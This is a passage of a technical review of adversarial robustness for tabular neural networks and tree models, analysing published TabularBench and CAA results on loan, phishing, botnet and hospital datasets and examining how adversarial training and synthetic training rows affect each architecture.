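| RLN | 68.1% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| VIME | 67.1% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| TabNet | 67.5% | 5.5% | 9.3% |
| TabTransformer | 70.2% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| STG | 66.0% | 63.7% | 62.1% |

RLN, VIME, TabNet and TabTransformer share a weakness that STG lacks. On LCLD, URL and WIDS, adversarial rows crafted against another model never lower STG's score by more than 12 points. This is the best evidence that STG's lead is real, and it suggests that STG uses different features from the other networks or responds to them differently.

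Gates that shut off most features do not by themselves make a model safer, even though they leave the attacker fewer features to exploit. Suppose a simplified model's score is a weighted sum of scaled features, and the attacker has to lower it by 0.8 within the Euclidean distance budget of 0.5. If one feature has a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of zero, changing that feature by 0.4 is enough. If four features have a weight of 0.5 each, the smallest change that works is 0.4 in all four, a distance of √(4 × 0.4²) = 0.8, which is over the budget.

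In this example, the model that uses fewer features is easier to fool. Leaving aside the feature rules, the attacker needs a distance of

m / ‖w‖

where m is the required change in the score and ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weights on the features that the attacker can change. Shutting a gate helps if it removes a changeable feature and the network does not shift the weight to another one. It helps most if the features that remain are immutable, like the 19 in the loan data that the lender controls.

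RLN is also sparse but has the lowest score on LCLD, so sparsity alone does not guarantee a high score. However, RLN is sparse in the connections between units, and a network can lose most of those connections and still use every feature.

Larger budgets give some indirect evidence. If STG's gates had left the attacker nothing useful to change, a larger budget would make no difference. This is STG's robust accuracy at four budgets, from the CAA paper:

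| Dataset | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 81.4% | 58.0% | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| WIDS | 70.3% | 63.8% | 50.2% | 7.8% |
| LCLD | 59.5% | 53.6% | 38.5% | 48.9% |

STG loses its lead on URL by ε = 1, where VIME scores 15.9%. The attacker can clearly reach features that matter on this dataset and only needs to move them further. STG's robustness on WIDS also breaks down eventually. Both results fit a model that responds weakly to each change better than one that ignores the features an attacker can change.

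Closed gates could still explain STG's result on LCLD, where it keeps 38.5% accuracy under attack at ε = 1 while the other four networks keep at most 2.2%. The rise to 48.9% at ε = 5 cannot reflect greater robustness, because any row within a distance of 1 is also within a distance of 5. The attack's search evidently does worse in a larger space, so the table cannot show whether any allowed change would fool STG on the remaining loans.

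None of these papers reports how many of STG's gates are open, which features they let through, or how many of those features an attacker can change. The trained models are public, so anyone could read the gате values from them. Training a plain MLP on only the features STG kept would then show whether feature selection is enough to produce STG's robustness.

The STG models may also just have been lucky, since the table at the start of this section has only one trained model per architecture and dataset. This is unlikely on LCLD, where Simonetto and colleagues trained six more STG models on unaltered rows plus various kinds of extra rows. The seven STG scores range from 22.2% to 59.5%, while the highest score for any other architecture under the same seven conditions is 10.1%. On URL, some of the TabNet models trained with extra rows score higher than STG, so STG's lead there is less secure.

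### Random forests and XGBoost

Many firms would use decision trees rather than a neural network for these tasks. A random forest trains many trees on random samples of the data and averages their predictions. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. In Simonetto and colleagues' results on clean data, XGBoost has a higher AUC than all five networks on LCLD, URL and WIDS, although the margin on LCLD is only 0.001.

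Djilani and colleagues attacked both kinds of tree model with CAA. A tree asks a series of questions such as "is the loan above $9,500?", so its output moves in jumps and has no useful gradient. CAPGD cannot run on it, which leaves only MOEVA. The fair comparison is therefore with the networks' scores under MOEVA alone, which come from the CAA paper:

| Model | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
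| STG | 55.4% | 58.2% | 68.8% |
| VIME | 24.1% | 56.5% | 59.4% |
| TabTransformer | 10.7% | 18.2% | 59.2% |
| RLN | 0.8% | 23.6% | 67.7% |
| TabNet | 0.8% | 17.5% | 13.9% |
| Random forest | 27.5% | 48.3% | 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 10.3% | 16.3% | 35.7% |

Both tree models are much less robust than STG on LCLD and WIDS. XGBoost has the higher AUC of the two, but it ranks last in robustness on URL and third from last on LCLD. The random forest does reasonably well on LCLD and URL but ranks last on WIDS, partly because even before the attack it identifies only 49.3% of the patients who died.

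The random forest's 27.5% on LCLD also overstates its robustness. When Djilani and colleagues tested the forest on the rows built to attack VIME, it caught only 6.5% of the bad loans. Those rows satisfy the same constraints and stay within the same budget, so the ones that fool the forest count as successful attacks on it, and its robust accuracy is at most 6.5%. MOEVA had missed many of these successful attacks when it targeted the forest directly.

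A likely reason is that small changes to a row often leave a forest's output unchanged, so the search has no information about which direction to take. Consistent with this, Djilani and colleagues found that the number of search generations matters particularly for the two tree models. The tree models' other scores may also be too high. A firm that switched from a neural network to trees would gain a little accuracy on clean data, but these results are no reason to expect better protection.

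### SAINT, FT-Transformer and other missing scores

SAINT (Somepalli and colleagues, 2021) uses attention more extensively than TabTransformer. It turns every feature into a vector, including the continuous ones, and alternates between two kinds of attention. The first mixes information across the features of a row, so an applicant's income can affect how the model treats her loan amount. The second mixes information across the rows in a batch, so the model can use similar applications when it assesses hers.

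This second kind would complicate an attack because a prediction for one applicant can depend on who else is in the batch. A row that fools the model in one batch might fail in another. MOEVA evaluates 100 candidates in each generation, all variants of the same application. If they went through SAINT together, they would influence one another's scores, which would not happen at a real lender. A fair test would have to fix the other rows in the batch and report them.

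FT-Transformer (Gorishniy and colleagues, 2021) also turns every feature into a vector and applies attention across the features, but it is simpler because it handles each row separately. Comparing it with TabTransformer could show the effect of passing the loan amount through the attention layers instead of around them.

The two 2024 papers and the 2025 study report no CAA scores for a plain MLP, SAINT or FT-Transformer. The 2023 preprint by Simonetto and colleagues has none either, because it tested only TabTransformer, RLN and VIME. We can't infer scores for SAINT or FT-Transformer from those of TabTransformer and TabNet, which differ widely on CTU and WIDS even though the two architectures are supposedly related.

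Evidence from a different attack, such as CaFA (Ben-Tov et al., 2024), would be useful here. CaFA attacks neural networks for tabular data under constraints that it extracts from the data automatically. Djilani and colleagues considered using it but concluded that it could not handle the number of constraints in their datasets. Any CaFA scores therefore come from other data and constraints, and cannot simply be added to the tables above.

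## What adversarial training does to each architecture

Adversarial training changes how the five networks rank in robustness. RLN rises from last place to second on LCLD. STG, which led on LCLD and WIDS after ordinary training, drops to third on LCLD and last on WIDS. TabNet stops working as a classifier on three of the four datasets.

### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training rows small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has done the most damage it can to each row:

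min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(h(x + δ; θ), y) ]

E is the average over the training rows. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem without the feature rules. Nobody can solve it exactly for a neural network, so training relies on an attack to approximate it. For the CAA paper, Simonetto and colleagues used the method that Aleksander Madry and colleagues introduced for images in 2017, with PGD as the attack. They chose it because earlier work had found it to be the only reliable defence against evasion attacks. The loop runs as follows:

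1. Take a batch of training rows.
2. Run PGD against the current model to find changes within ε that raise the loss.
3. Keep the original labels and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered rows.
4. Take the next batch and attack the updated model.

Suppose the model estimates a risk of 0.7 for a loan that was later charged off, and PGD finds a nearby row with an estimated risk of 0.45. The label stays "charged off", so the update raises the model's risk estimate for the altered row. When TabularBench mixes synthetic rows into training, it attacks only half of the real rows and half of the synthetic ones, so the model also learns from unaltered rows.

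PGD ignores the feature rules here, so the altered loans may violate the instalment formula. In their 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues concluded that such invalid rows, which take little compute to generate, are sufficient for training. But they did not train any models on valid altered rows, so their results show that invalid rows help but don't show whether valid ones would help more.

The training budget is less clear. The preprint gives ε = 4/255, or about 0.016. The TabularBench paper gives no training budget, but its adversarially trained TabTransformer, RLN and VIME have exactly the same clean recall on URL and CTU as the preprint's, so they are probably the same models. Djilani and colleagues trained their foundation models at ε = 0.3 and attacked them at 0.5, citing TabularBench as the precedent, but they used conventional models that were already trained.

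Both figures are below the test budget of 0.5, and 0.016 is far below it. Even if 4/255 limits each feature separately, as is common for pixels, moving all 63 URL features by that amount gives a Euclidean distance of only 0.12. The test therefore allows larger changes than training did.

### Fifteen gains and four losses

These are the robust accuracies under CAA after ordinary and then adversarial training, for models without synthetic or recombined rows:

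| Model | LCLD | URL | WIDS | CTU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9% → 70.3% | 8.9% → 56.7% | 45.9% → 65.1% | 95.3% → 95.3% |
| RLN | 0.0% → 63.0% | 10.8% → 56.2% | 60.9% → 66.6% | 94.0% → 97.1% |
| VIME | 2.4% → 10.4% | 49.5% → 69.8% | 50.3% → 52.1% | 40.8% → 94.0% |
| STG | 53.6% → 12.1% | 58.0% → 90.0% | 63.8% → 45.2% | 95.3% → 95.1% |
| TabNet | 0.4% → 0.0% | 11.0% → 91.8% | 5.3% → 58.4% | 0.0% → 0.2% |

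The TabularBench paper states that adversarial training improves robust accuracy in all cases, but in its own results, only 15 of the 20 scores above rise, while four fall and one stays the same. The CAA paper has the same results but describes them correctly, noting in a heading that adversarial training "can degrade clean and robust performance".

The losses recurred when Djilani and colleagues attacked the same trained LCLD, URL and WIDS models again. All 15 scores came within four points of the originals, including 13.4% for STG on LCLD. Their introduction gives 81.5% for an adversarially trained STG on LCLD, which contradicts their table. That figure may come from an STG trained with synthetic rows, since TabularBench includes one that scores 81.2%.

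RLN's gain on LCLD is the most convincing. Its AUC barely changes, from 0.719 to 0.716, and the share of good borrowers it rejects, calculated from its accuracy and recall, rises only from 37% to 39%. TabTransformer gains about as much, but the share of good borrowers it rejects rises more, from 38% to 45%.

Training on impossible loans provides this protection even though attacks that ignore the rules never succeed on LCLD. A likely reason is that PGD finds the directions in which the model's score changes fastest, and training flattens the score in those directions, which also limits how far an attacker can move the score with valid changes nearby.

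VIME barely benefits from adversarial training on LCLD, and the papers don't explain why. The architecture is probably not the obstacle, because all six VIME models trained adversarially with added rows score above 50% on that dataset. Training on valid altered rows might also help, but nobody has tried it on these networks.

On URL every network gains, but some of them also raise many more false alarms. The last two columns are calculated from each model's precision and recall:

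| Model | Robust accuracy | False alarms per 1,000 legitimate addresses, ordinary training | False alarms, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 11.0% → 91.8% | 45 | 594 |
| STG | 58.0% → 90.0% | 95 | 218 |
| VIME | 49.5% → 69.8% | 71 | 85 |
| TabTransformer | 8.9% → 56.7% | 57 | 79 |
| RLN | 10.8% → 56.2% | 55 | 86 |

With adversarial training, TabTransformer and RLN each gain more than 45 points, but each also raises about 20 to 30 more false alarms. TabNet and STG rank highest, but they also wrongly flag more legitimate addresses than the other architectures.

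Adversarial training also protects better against gradient attacks than against search. In Djilani and colleagues' tests on URL, the adversarially trained RLN keeps 81.3% under CAPGD but only 52.3% under CAA, which adds MOEVA, and TabTransformer drops from 81.0% to 52.9%. Both were trained on rows generated by a gradient attack, so the gap isn't surprising. It almost disappears on LCLD, where RLN keeps 64.3% under CAPGD and 63.0% under CAA.

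Attackers without access to the model also do worse after adversarial training. In the 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues found that it protected models on URL and LCLD against rows built to fool other models. VIME on LCLD was again the exception.

### STG loses recall more than resistance

Adversarial training lowers STG's robust accuracy on LCLD from 53.6% to 12.1%, almost entirely because its clean recall falls from 66.4% to 15.6%. Its survival rate, the share of correctly detected examples that stay correct under attack, falls only from 81% to 78%. If the survival rate had not changed, robust accuracy would still have fallen to 12.6%, so lower recall accounts for 41 of the 41.5 points lost.

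On WIDS, however, STG becomes easier to attack, with its survival rate falling from 82% to 72%. Lower recall still accounts for about two-thirds of the loss in robust accuracy. Clean recall falls from 77.6% to 62.6%, which by itself would have lowered robust accuracy to about 51.5%. The actual score is 45.2%.

Much of the lost recall seems to come from the model flagging fewer rows. On LCLD, STG rejects about 42% of applications after ordinary training and about 8% after adversarial training. Its AUC falls only from 0.709 to 0.679 with adversarial training, so it still ranks applicants by risk nearly as well.

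On WIDS, adversarial training barely changes STG's AUC (0.866 and 0.865) but raises its MCC from 0.361 to 0.424. Judged by MCC, the adversarially trained STG is the better classifier, even though its robust accuracy is 18.6 points lower. It flags about 15% of patients instead of 27%, so it catches fewer of those who died but raises far fewer false alarms.

With a lower threshold, STG's recall and robust accuracy could both recover considerably, but Simonetto and colleagues did not test other thresholds.

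The gates may partly explain the change. A feature that PGD keeps altering reduces the training loss by less, so its benefit may no longer outweigh λ, the penalty for an open gate. The preprint reused settings tuned for ordinary training, and if the later work did the same for STG, its λ may have been too high for adversarial training. Comparing the gate values from both versions of the model would show whether more gates had closed.

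### Why TabNet collapses

TabNet shows the largest gain in the results, 80.8 points on URL, but adversarial training makes it useless as a classifier on LCLD, WIDS and CTU. The share of other rows it wrongly flags is again calculated.

| Dataset | Critical class, share of data | Clean recall after adversarial training | Other rows wrongly flagged | AUC, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
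| LCLD | 20% | 0.0% | 0% | 0.722 → 0.656 |
| URL | 50% | 99.5% | 59% | 0.986 → 0.947 |
| WIDS | 9% | 98.4% | 98% | 0.870 → 0.835 |
| CTU | 0.7% | 0.2% | almost 0% | 0.996 → 0.978 |

On CTU, the adversarially trained model flags two of about 55,000 test rows, and one of those two is botnet traffic. On URL, it is still somewhat useful, but its precision is only 0.63, compared with 0.95 after ordinary training.

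Class imbalance could explain why TabNet collapses on LCLD and CTU, where it gives all or nearly all rows the label of the larger class. Imbalance doesn't explain the collapse on WIDS, where TabNet predicts death for almost every patient although only 9% died, or on URL, where the classes are equal in size. The other four networks learned from the same unbalanced data without collapsing.

A badly placed threshold fits the results better. On CTU, TabNet detects only one of 407 botnet rows, but its AUC is 0.978, so it scores nearly all botnet rows higher than nearly all legitimate ones. It misses the other botnet rows because their scores still fall below the cut-off. Tuning the models for AUC would not have revealed the misplaced threshold.

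The scores may have moved because of how TabNet rescales its internal values. It collects averages from training batches and reuses them at prediction time. If those batches mix real rows with altered ones, the averages may not suit real rows alone, and every score could shift in the same direction. This would leave the ranking of rows mostly intact but put nearly all of them on one side of the threshold.

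TabNet also often collapses in ordinary training when synthetic or recombined rows are added, which is consistent with this explanation. Of the 23 TabNets trained this way, 14 have an MCC below 0.05, whereas all four trained only on unaltered real rows work. The common factor in both cases may be training batches that differ from the rows TabNet later has to classify.

Unstable training could also explain TabNet's collapse. The benchmark has only one trained model for each setting, so we can't tell whether it would happen again from a different random start.

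Simonetto and colleagues investigated only the synthetic data as an explanation. They compared rows from WGAN, a generator whose use led to a collapse on LCLD, with rows from two generators they considered healthy, and found no obvious difference. Synthetic data cannot explain the TabNet results in the table above, because those models had no synthetic rows. To test the other explanations, someone could retrain TabNet from several random starts, recompute its averages on unaltered rows, and choose a new threshold on validation data.

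### Does better clean performance now mean better robustness?

Simonetto and colleagues report that clean and robust accuracy are almost unrelated after ordinary training but strongly correlated after adversarial training. The correlation rises from 0.15 to 0.76 on LCLD, from 0.19 to 0.70 on URL and from 0.03 to 0.79 on WIDS. Each correlation covers all the augmentation settings, including models trained without added rows.

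This correlation does not by itself show that the better classifiers are also safer after adversarial training, because robust accuracy is clean recall multiplied by the survival rate. If every model had a survival rate of 90%, the correlation would be exactly 1, even if some models had high recall only because they flagged more rows.

The pattern is similar on LCLD. Excluding TabNet, 21 of the 28 models have survival rates below 15% after ordinary training, while the other seven, all STG, are above 60%. Survival varies too much for clean recall to predict robust accuracy. After adversarial training, 22 of the 28 have survival rates of at least 80%, so robust accuracy mostly follows clean recall.

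AUC is a better measure for testing whether good classifiers are more robust, because a model cannot raise it just by flagging more rows. The correlation between AUC and robust accuracy, calculated from the detailed results, is 0.04 on LCLD and 0.03 on WIDS for the adversarially trained models that did not collapse, again excluding TabNet.

Collapsed models could also inflate the published correlations, since most of them score about 0% or 100% on both measures. Simonetto and colleagues seem to have left out the clearest cases of collapse, because the detailed results give their correlation of 0.76 for LCLD only without the six TabNets whose MCC is exactly 0. With those six included, the correlation is 0.91.

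Some nearly collapsed models remain, and they have a large effect:

- **CTU:** The published correlation after adversarial training is 1.00. It falls to 0.54 without two TabNets that catch 0.2% and 1.5% of botnet traffic.
- **LCLD:** The correlation falls from 0.76 to 0.56 without the two remaining models with the lowest recall, a TabNet and an STG.
- **WIDS:** Here the TabNets hide a correlation. Without them, it rises from 0.53 after ordinary training to 0.95 after adversarial training, instead of from 0.03 to 0.79.

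The correlation rises on LCLD and WIDS even without TabNet, but mainly because adversarial training makes survival rates higher and more similar. A lender that chose an adversarially trained model by its clean recall would probably get high robust accuracy, but the model might also reject a large share of good borrowers.

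## Synthetic and recombined training rows

Data augmentation adds training rows that don't describe a real loan, patient or web address. Combined with adversarial training, it produces some of the largest gains in robustness in TabularBench, such as VIME's rise from 10.4% to 76.8% on LCLD. It also causes some large losses, and several of the gains come partly from models flagging more rows.

The idea comes from image research, where the evidence for it was mixed. Networks in adversarial training often overfit: their robust accuracy keeps rising on training images while it falls on new ones. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (Simonetto, 2024) contrasts two responses to this problem. Rice and colleagues found that stopping training early worked better than augmentation, while Rebuffi and colleagues found that augmentation helped considerably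 when combined with other regularisation.

### Six ways to make a row

Five of the benchmark's six methods are generators, which learn the distribution of the training data and produce new labeled rows. Three are generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains one network to turn random numbers into rows and a second to tell those rows from real ones, until the second network often fails to do so.

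- WGAN produces rows with a basic GAN whose training signal is the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far the synthetic distribution is from the real one. Its designers did not have tables in mind.
- TableGAN adds a classifier that learns how the label depends on the other features. This makes it less likely to produce a loan that looks risky in every respect but carries the label "repaid".
- CTGAN produces rows on request for a given category, such as loans for a small business. During training it requests rare categories more often than they occur, so that it learns them properly. It also allows for continuous values that cluster around several peaks, as loan amounts do around round numbers.
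- TVAE compresses each real row into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the row from them. It then produces new rows by decoding random numbers.
- GOGGLE learns a graph that links features that depend on one another, and generates each feature from its neighbours in the graph.

CutMix, the sixth method, needs no generator. It mixes half the features of two real rows of the same class. If one repaid loan is for $10,000 with an instalment of $332.14 and another is for $20,000 with an instalment of $664.29, CutMix may combine the $20,000 with the $332.14, which breaks the instalment formula. Generators can also produce rows that violate constraints. TabularBench offers synthetic data with and without the constraints enforced, but does not specify which kind it used to train its models.

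### How the rows enter training

Simonetto and colleagues generated 100 synthetic rows for every real one, or 1,143,000 for the URL dataset. In ordinary training, each batch of real rows gets an equally large random batch of added rows. All testing uses only real rows.

Adversarial training alters half of the rows of each kind, so the loss that Simonetto gives for a batch of m rows is an average over four groups of m/4 rows each:

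loss = (1/m) × [Σ ℓ(real) + Σ ℓ(PGD(real)) + Σ ℓ(added) + Σ ℓ(PGD(added))]

A batch of 1,000 rows therefore contains 250 unaltered real loans, 250 attacked real loans, 250 added loans and 250 attacked added loans.

### Ordinary training: more flags, little protection

On LCLD, added rows make little difference to three of the networks if training is otherwise ordinary. TabTransformer's best score is 10.1%, with TableGAN rows, compared with 7.9% without added rows. RLN never scores above 0.5%, and VIME scores slightly lower with each of the six methods than the 2.4% it scores without them.

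CTGAN raises STG's robust accuracy from 53.6% to 59.5% because the model flags more applicants, about 63% instead of 42% (calculated from recall, precision and a base rate of 20%). This lifts clean recall from 66.4% to 83.3%, but the survival rate falls from 81% to 71%, and the model rejects 58% of good borrowers, up from 36%. Its AUC is nearly unchanged (0.709 and 0.705), so it ranks applicants about as well as before but applies a different cutoff.

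The label mix of the synthetic rows probably explains much of this shift. Simonetto and colleagues compared loans from three generators using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For a label with two values, this is the difference between the shares of charged-off loans. CTGAN's rows therefore contain 29 percentage points more charged-off loans than TableGAN's, and WGAN's about 10 points more. The direction of these differences comes from the accompanying t-tests and assumes that one comparison lists its generators in reverse order, as all six of its signs suggest. TableGAN's share cannot be below zero, so CTGAN's must be at least 29%, compared with 20% in the real data.

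A likely source of the surplus is that CTGAN selects categories in proportion to the logarithm of their frequency, which overrepresents rare ones. The LCLD training set has about 732,000 repaid loans and 183,000 charged-off ones, so when CTGAN selects a value for the label, it would select "charged-off" 47% of the time.

A model trained on a higher share of bad loans estimates higher risks. Suppose 20% of the real loans in each batch are bad and 40% of the synthetic ones are, with half the batch synthetic, so that 30% of the whole batch is bad. The odds of default in the training data then rise from 0.25 to 0.43, a factor of 1.7. If the synthetic loans are otherwise realistic, the model's estimated odds for each applicant rise by the same factor. An applicant with an estimated risk of 0.40 would then get 0.53 and be rejected instead of accepted at a threshold of 0.5.

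The clean recall of the ordinarily trained models broadly follows the label mix:

| Added rows | Charged-off loans compared with TableGAN's rows | STG | VIME | TabTransformer | RLN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableGAN | – | 50.9% | 60.6% | 67.8% | 67.2% |
| WGAN | +10 points | 60.6% | 65.8% | 68.4% | 66.8% |
| CTGAN | +29 points | 84.1% | 76.6% | 71.5% | 70.3% |

The label mix cannot fully explain why the threshold moves, because CutMix also moves it. CutMix keeps each row's class, so it should not change the label mix much unless it draws more pairs from one class than the other. Yet STG trained with CutMix rows flags only about 17% of applicants, and its robust accuracy falls to 22.2%.

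Ordinary training with added rows works better on other datasets. On URL, CTGAN rows raise STG's robust accuracy from 58.0% to 69.3%, while false alarms rise only from about 95 to 105 per 1,000 legitimate addresses. On CTU, TabNet's robust accuracy rises from zero to 95.3% with TableGAN rows and 95.1% with WGAN rows. Precision is about 98% in both cases, so these gains are real, but TabNet flags nothing when trained with CTGAN, TVAE or CutMix rows.

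### Adversarial training: large gains for VIME and STG

Added rows have much larger effects on LCLD when training is also adversarial. These are the robust accuracies for the four networks that still work as classifiers:

| Added rows | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 63.0% | 10.4% | 12.1% |
| CTGAN | 78.5% | 54.3% | 76.8% | 81.2% |
| TVAE | 66.5% | 64.3% | 66.1% | 67.8% |
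| CutMix | 71.0% | 47.0% | 52.9% | 36.2% |
| GOGGLE | 60.5% | 32.0% | 53.2% | 68.2% |
| TableGAN | 56.4% | 47.9% | 53.7% | 60.1% |
| WGAN | 62.8% | 40.2% | 53.0% | 59.7% |

All six methods help VIME and STG, which did badly in adversarial training without added rows, but most hurt TabTransformer and RLN, which did well.

Three of the networks score highest with CTGAN rows, and VIME and STG keep more than 97% of their correct detections under attack. But these scores again come with a shifted threshold, at which STG rejects 58% of good borrowers, TabTransformer 54% and VIME 53%.

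TVAE gives the more useful result. With its rows, all four networks reach 64% to 68% robust accuracy and reject 38% to 40% of good borrowers. VIME's robust accuracy rises by 56 points, while the share of good borrowers it rejects rises only from 35% to 39%. A lower threshold cannot explain this gain, because VIME's clean recall barely changes while its survival rate rises from 16% to 97%. STG's improvement comes more from recall, which had fallen to 15.6% in adversarial training and returns to 68.9% with TVAE rows.

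Added rows can also weaken a model. Training RLN with rows from GOGGLE barely changes its clean recall, from 69.5% to 67.8%, but cuts its survival rate from 91% to 47%. GOGGLE is meant to capture dependencies between features, yet RLN does worse with its rows than with those from any other method. TabularBench does not explain why.

Part of VIME's gain might come from changes in training other than the added rows. Some of the models trained without added rows appear to date from the 2023 preprint, which used a very small training budget. If Simonetto and colleagues trained the later models with a larger budget, that would explain some of the gain. Retraining VIME without added rows under the later settings would separate the two effects.

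Most changes on URL are smaller. GOGGLE raises RLN from 56.2% to 66.1% and VIME from 69.8% to 73.7%, and CTGAN raises TabTransformer from 56.7% to 66.0%. Every method lowers STG's score. The five generators lower it from 90.0% to between 79% and 86%, but also cut false alarms from 218 per 1,000 legitimate addresses to between 148 and 178. CutMix lowers STG's score the most, to 42.7%, with clean recall falling from 94.3% to 75.5% and the survival rate from 95% to 57%.

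On WIDS, training with CTGAN rows raises STG from 45.2% to 73.8%, but the model then flags about 40% of patients instead of 15%. TVAE again brings gains with smaller side effects. It raises VIME from 52.1% to 61.8% and RLN from 66.6% to 71.1%, with almost no change in recall and three or four more false alarms per 100 survivors.

### A test on a bank's own data

Simonetto repeated the experiment at the bank BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg, on 1,093,587 labelled records, with every method except GOGGLE. The table gives robust accuracy, and the columns with added rows show whichever method scored highest for that network:

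| Model | Ordinary | Ordinary, added rows | Adversarial | Adversarial, added rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 73.0% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 39.2% |
| RLN | 43.3% | 72.0% | 75.5% | 74.8% |
| TabNet | 26.2% | 60.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| TabTransformer | 19.2% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 70.2% |
| VIME | 8.1% | 2.5% | 1.2% | 31.9% |

In adversarial training, added rows again help VIME, though its score recovers only partly, and they help TabTransformer even more. But they roughly halve STG's score, which they had multiplied on LCLD. In ordinary training, RLN gains 29 points from added rows, whereas it gained almost nothing on LCLD. A method's effect on one financial dataset is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

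The decision threshold moved here too. An ordinary STG had an accuracy of 66.2% and detected 74.6% of the critical class. An adversarially trained STG with WGAN-generated rows in its training data had almost the same accuracy, 66.3%, but detected only 11.5% of the critical class.

### Is CutMix the best method, or CTGAN?

TabularBench singles out CutMix as the best method for robustness and CTGAN as the best for clean performance. Its detailed results support neither claim.

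According to the paper, CutMix is often the best method for robustness, leading in 7 of the 20 combinations of network and dataset. But in the detailed results, CutMix does not have the highest robust accuracy in any of the 20, with either ordinary or adversarial training. It comes closest with VIME on LCLD after ordinary training, where it scores 2.0%, higher than the other five methods but lower than the model trained without added rows.

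After ordinary training, CutMix has the highest clean MCC of the six methods in exactly seven combinations, and the highest clean AUC in seven as well, not counting a tie. The claim's figure of seven may therefore describe clean performance by mistake, although the match could be a coincidence. The August 2024 preprint, the version published at NeurIPS and the thesis all repeat the claim. But the thesis's examples of the best method for particular networks are CTGAN, TVAE and GOGGLE, which agrees with the detailed results.

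The paper's claim about CTGAN relies on recall as the measure of clean performance, and recall favours models that flag more rows. By MCC, CTGAN is the worst of the six methods on LCLD for STG, TabTransformer, RLN and VIME, in both kinds of training.

### Can added rows replace adversarial training?

Generating rows once and reusing them for every model would be simpler than attacking each model throughout its training. Simonetto and colleagues say that augmentation alone can outperform adversarial training on URL, and give CTGAN and GOGGLE as examples. Within a single architecture, that is true only of TabNet:

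| Model on URL | Adversarial training, no added rows | Best score from ordinary training with added rows |
|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 91.8% | 95.2% (WGAN) |
| STG | 90.0% | 74.5% (GOGGLE) |
| VIME | 69.8% | 54.8% (CTGAN) |
| TabTransformer | 56.7% | 25.3% (CTGAN) |
| RLN | 56.2% | 21.9% (CTGAN) |

Even for TabNet, GOGGLE does not beat adversarial training, at 89.6%. The claim does hold when different architectures are compared, since an STG trained with GOGGLE rows but without adversarial training beats an adversarially trained VIME. However, that comparison mixes the effects of the rows and the network. Simonetto is more careful in one passage of the thesis, naming TabNet on URL as the only case in which augmentation alone beats every adversarially trained version of the same network.

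TabNet's score of 95.2% has limited value because that model wrongly flags about 77% of legitimate addresses. With TableGAN rows, TabNet scores 87.8% and wrongly flags about 18%. This is a better tradeoff than adversarial training, with which TabNet scores 91.8% but wrongly flags 59%.

TabNet's scores on URL are also unusually similar. Six of its 12 models with added rows score between 89.1% and 89.9%, and all six wrongly flag between 19% and 24% of legitimate addresses. They may all rely on the same few features that the attacker cannot change. Some of the dataset's unchangeable features come from outside services, such as whether Google has indexed the address. If the models do rely on the same few features, the added rows make TabNet robust by training it to use them, and a phisher who could influence those features would evade the models much more easily.

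### The search for what causes collapse

To explain the collapses on LCLD, Simonetto and colleagues compared the rows generated by WGAN with those from TableGAN and CTGAN, which they considered healthy. They looked at the label and five features: loan amount, term, interest rate, instalment and sub-grade (a finer version of Lending Club's credit grade).

Plots of these distributions showed no sign of a problem. WGAN's rows resembled TableGAN's more than TableGAN's resembled CTGAN's, although TableGAN and CTGAN were both supposed to be sound. Three statistical tests on each pair of generators also showed no pattern that distinguished WGAN. Nearly every difference was statistically significant, but even small differences are significant in samples this large (roughly half a million rows per generator, judging by the test statistics).

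They trained a classifier to tell WGAN's rows from TableGAN's, and it did no better than chance. An out-of-distribution detector, which uses the size of a network's raw outputs to spot unfamiliar rows, had an AUC of 0.500, also equivalent to chance. They concluded that no evident property of the generated rows explained the collapse.

The classifier's failure is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it missed a difference that the team's KS test had found. The test showed a gap of 12 percentage points between the two generators on loan term. With equal numbers of rows from each generator, a simple rule based on loan term alone would be right 56% of the time, but the classifier scored only 50% even though it had access to the term.

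The comparison also started from a doubtful division into healthy and problematic generators, because only TabNet collapses on LCLD, and it collapses with the "healthy" generators too. Its MCC is at most 0.031 with any of the six methods, in either kind of training. The other four networks work normally with WGAN rows and reach MCCs of about 0.24 to 0.25 after ordinary training. The cause is therefore more likely to be how TabNet handles mixed batches than anything specific to WGAN.

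CTU and WIDS would have been better datasets to examine. Nine models other than TabNets collapse in the benchmark, all on these two datasets, which have the smallest critical classes. Seven of the nine used CTGAN rows and two used TVAE rows, and all nine flag nearly every input as critical. A surplus of critical rows would produce this behavior. Botnet traffic makes up 0.74% of the CTU training data, but under the logarithmic rule, CTGAN would pick it about 37% of the time when it picks a label.

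A surplus of critical rows does not explain every case. VIME trained with CTGAN rows on WIDS, for example, can no longer rank patients by risk, and TVAE does not target rare categories. Counting the labels in each synthetic dataset would be a quick first check for a surplus. Retraining the nine models on rows with the real label mix would then show how many recover.

### Choosing rows with the model in mind

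The five generators in the benchmark learn only from the data. Some later methods also use the classifier that will train on the new rows. *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (2025) contrasts CTGAN and TVAE with an attack that uses both the data and the network. The method adds the attack's worst-case rows to the training data with their correct labels, so it is closer to adversarial training than to the generators.

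*Active Tabular Augmentation via Policy-Guided Diffusion Inpainting* (2026) addresses small datasets, where each harmful row added can do outsized damage to the model. Its method selects synthetic rows conservatively, and the paper recommends checking any gain on held-out real data. A similar filter might have excluded the CTGAN rows that ruined VIME on WIDS.

*Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (Peroni, Le and Sheinin, 2025) adjusts the data generator during training to produce datasets that are difficult for the model. This raised the mean normalised AUC of TabPFN v2, a pretrained model, by up to 6%, but AUC measures classification quality, which is a poor guide to robustness.

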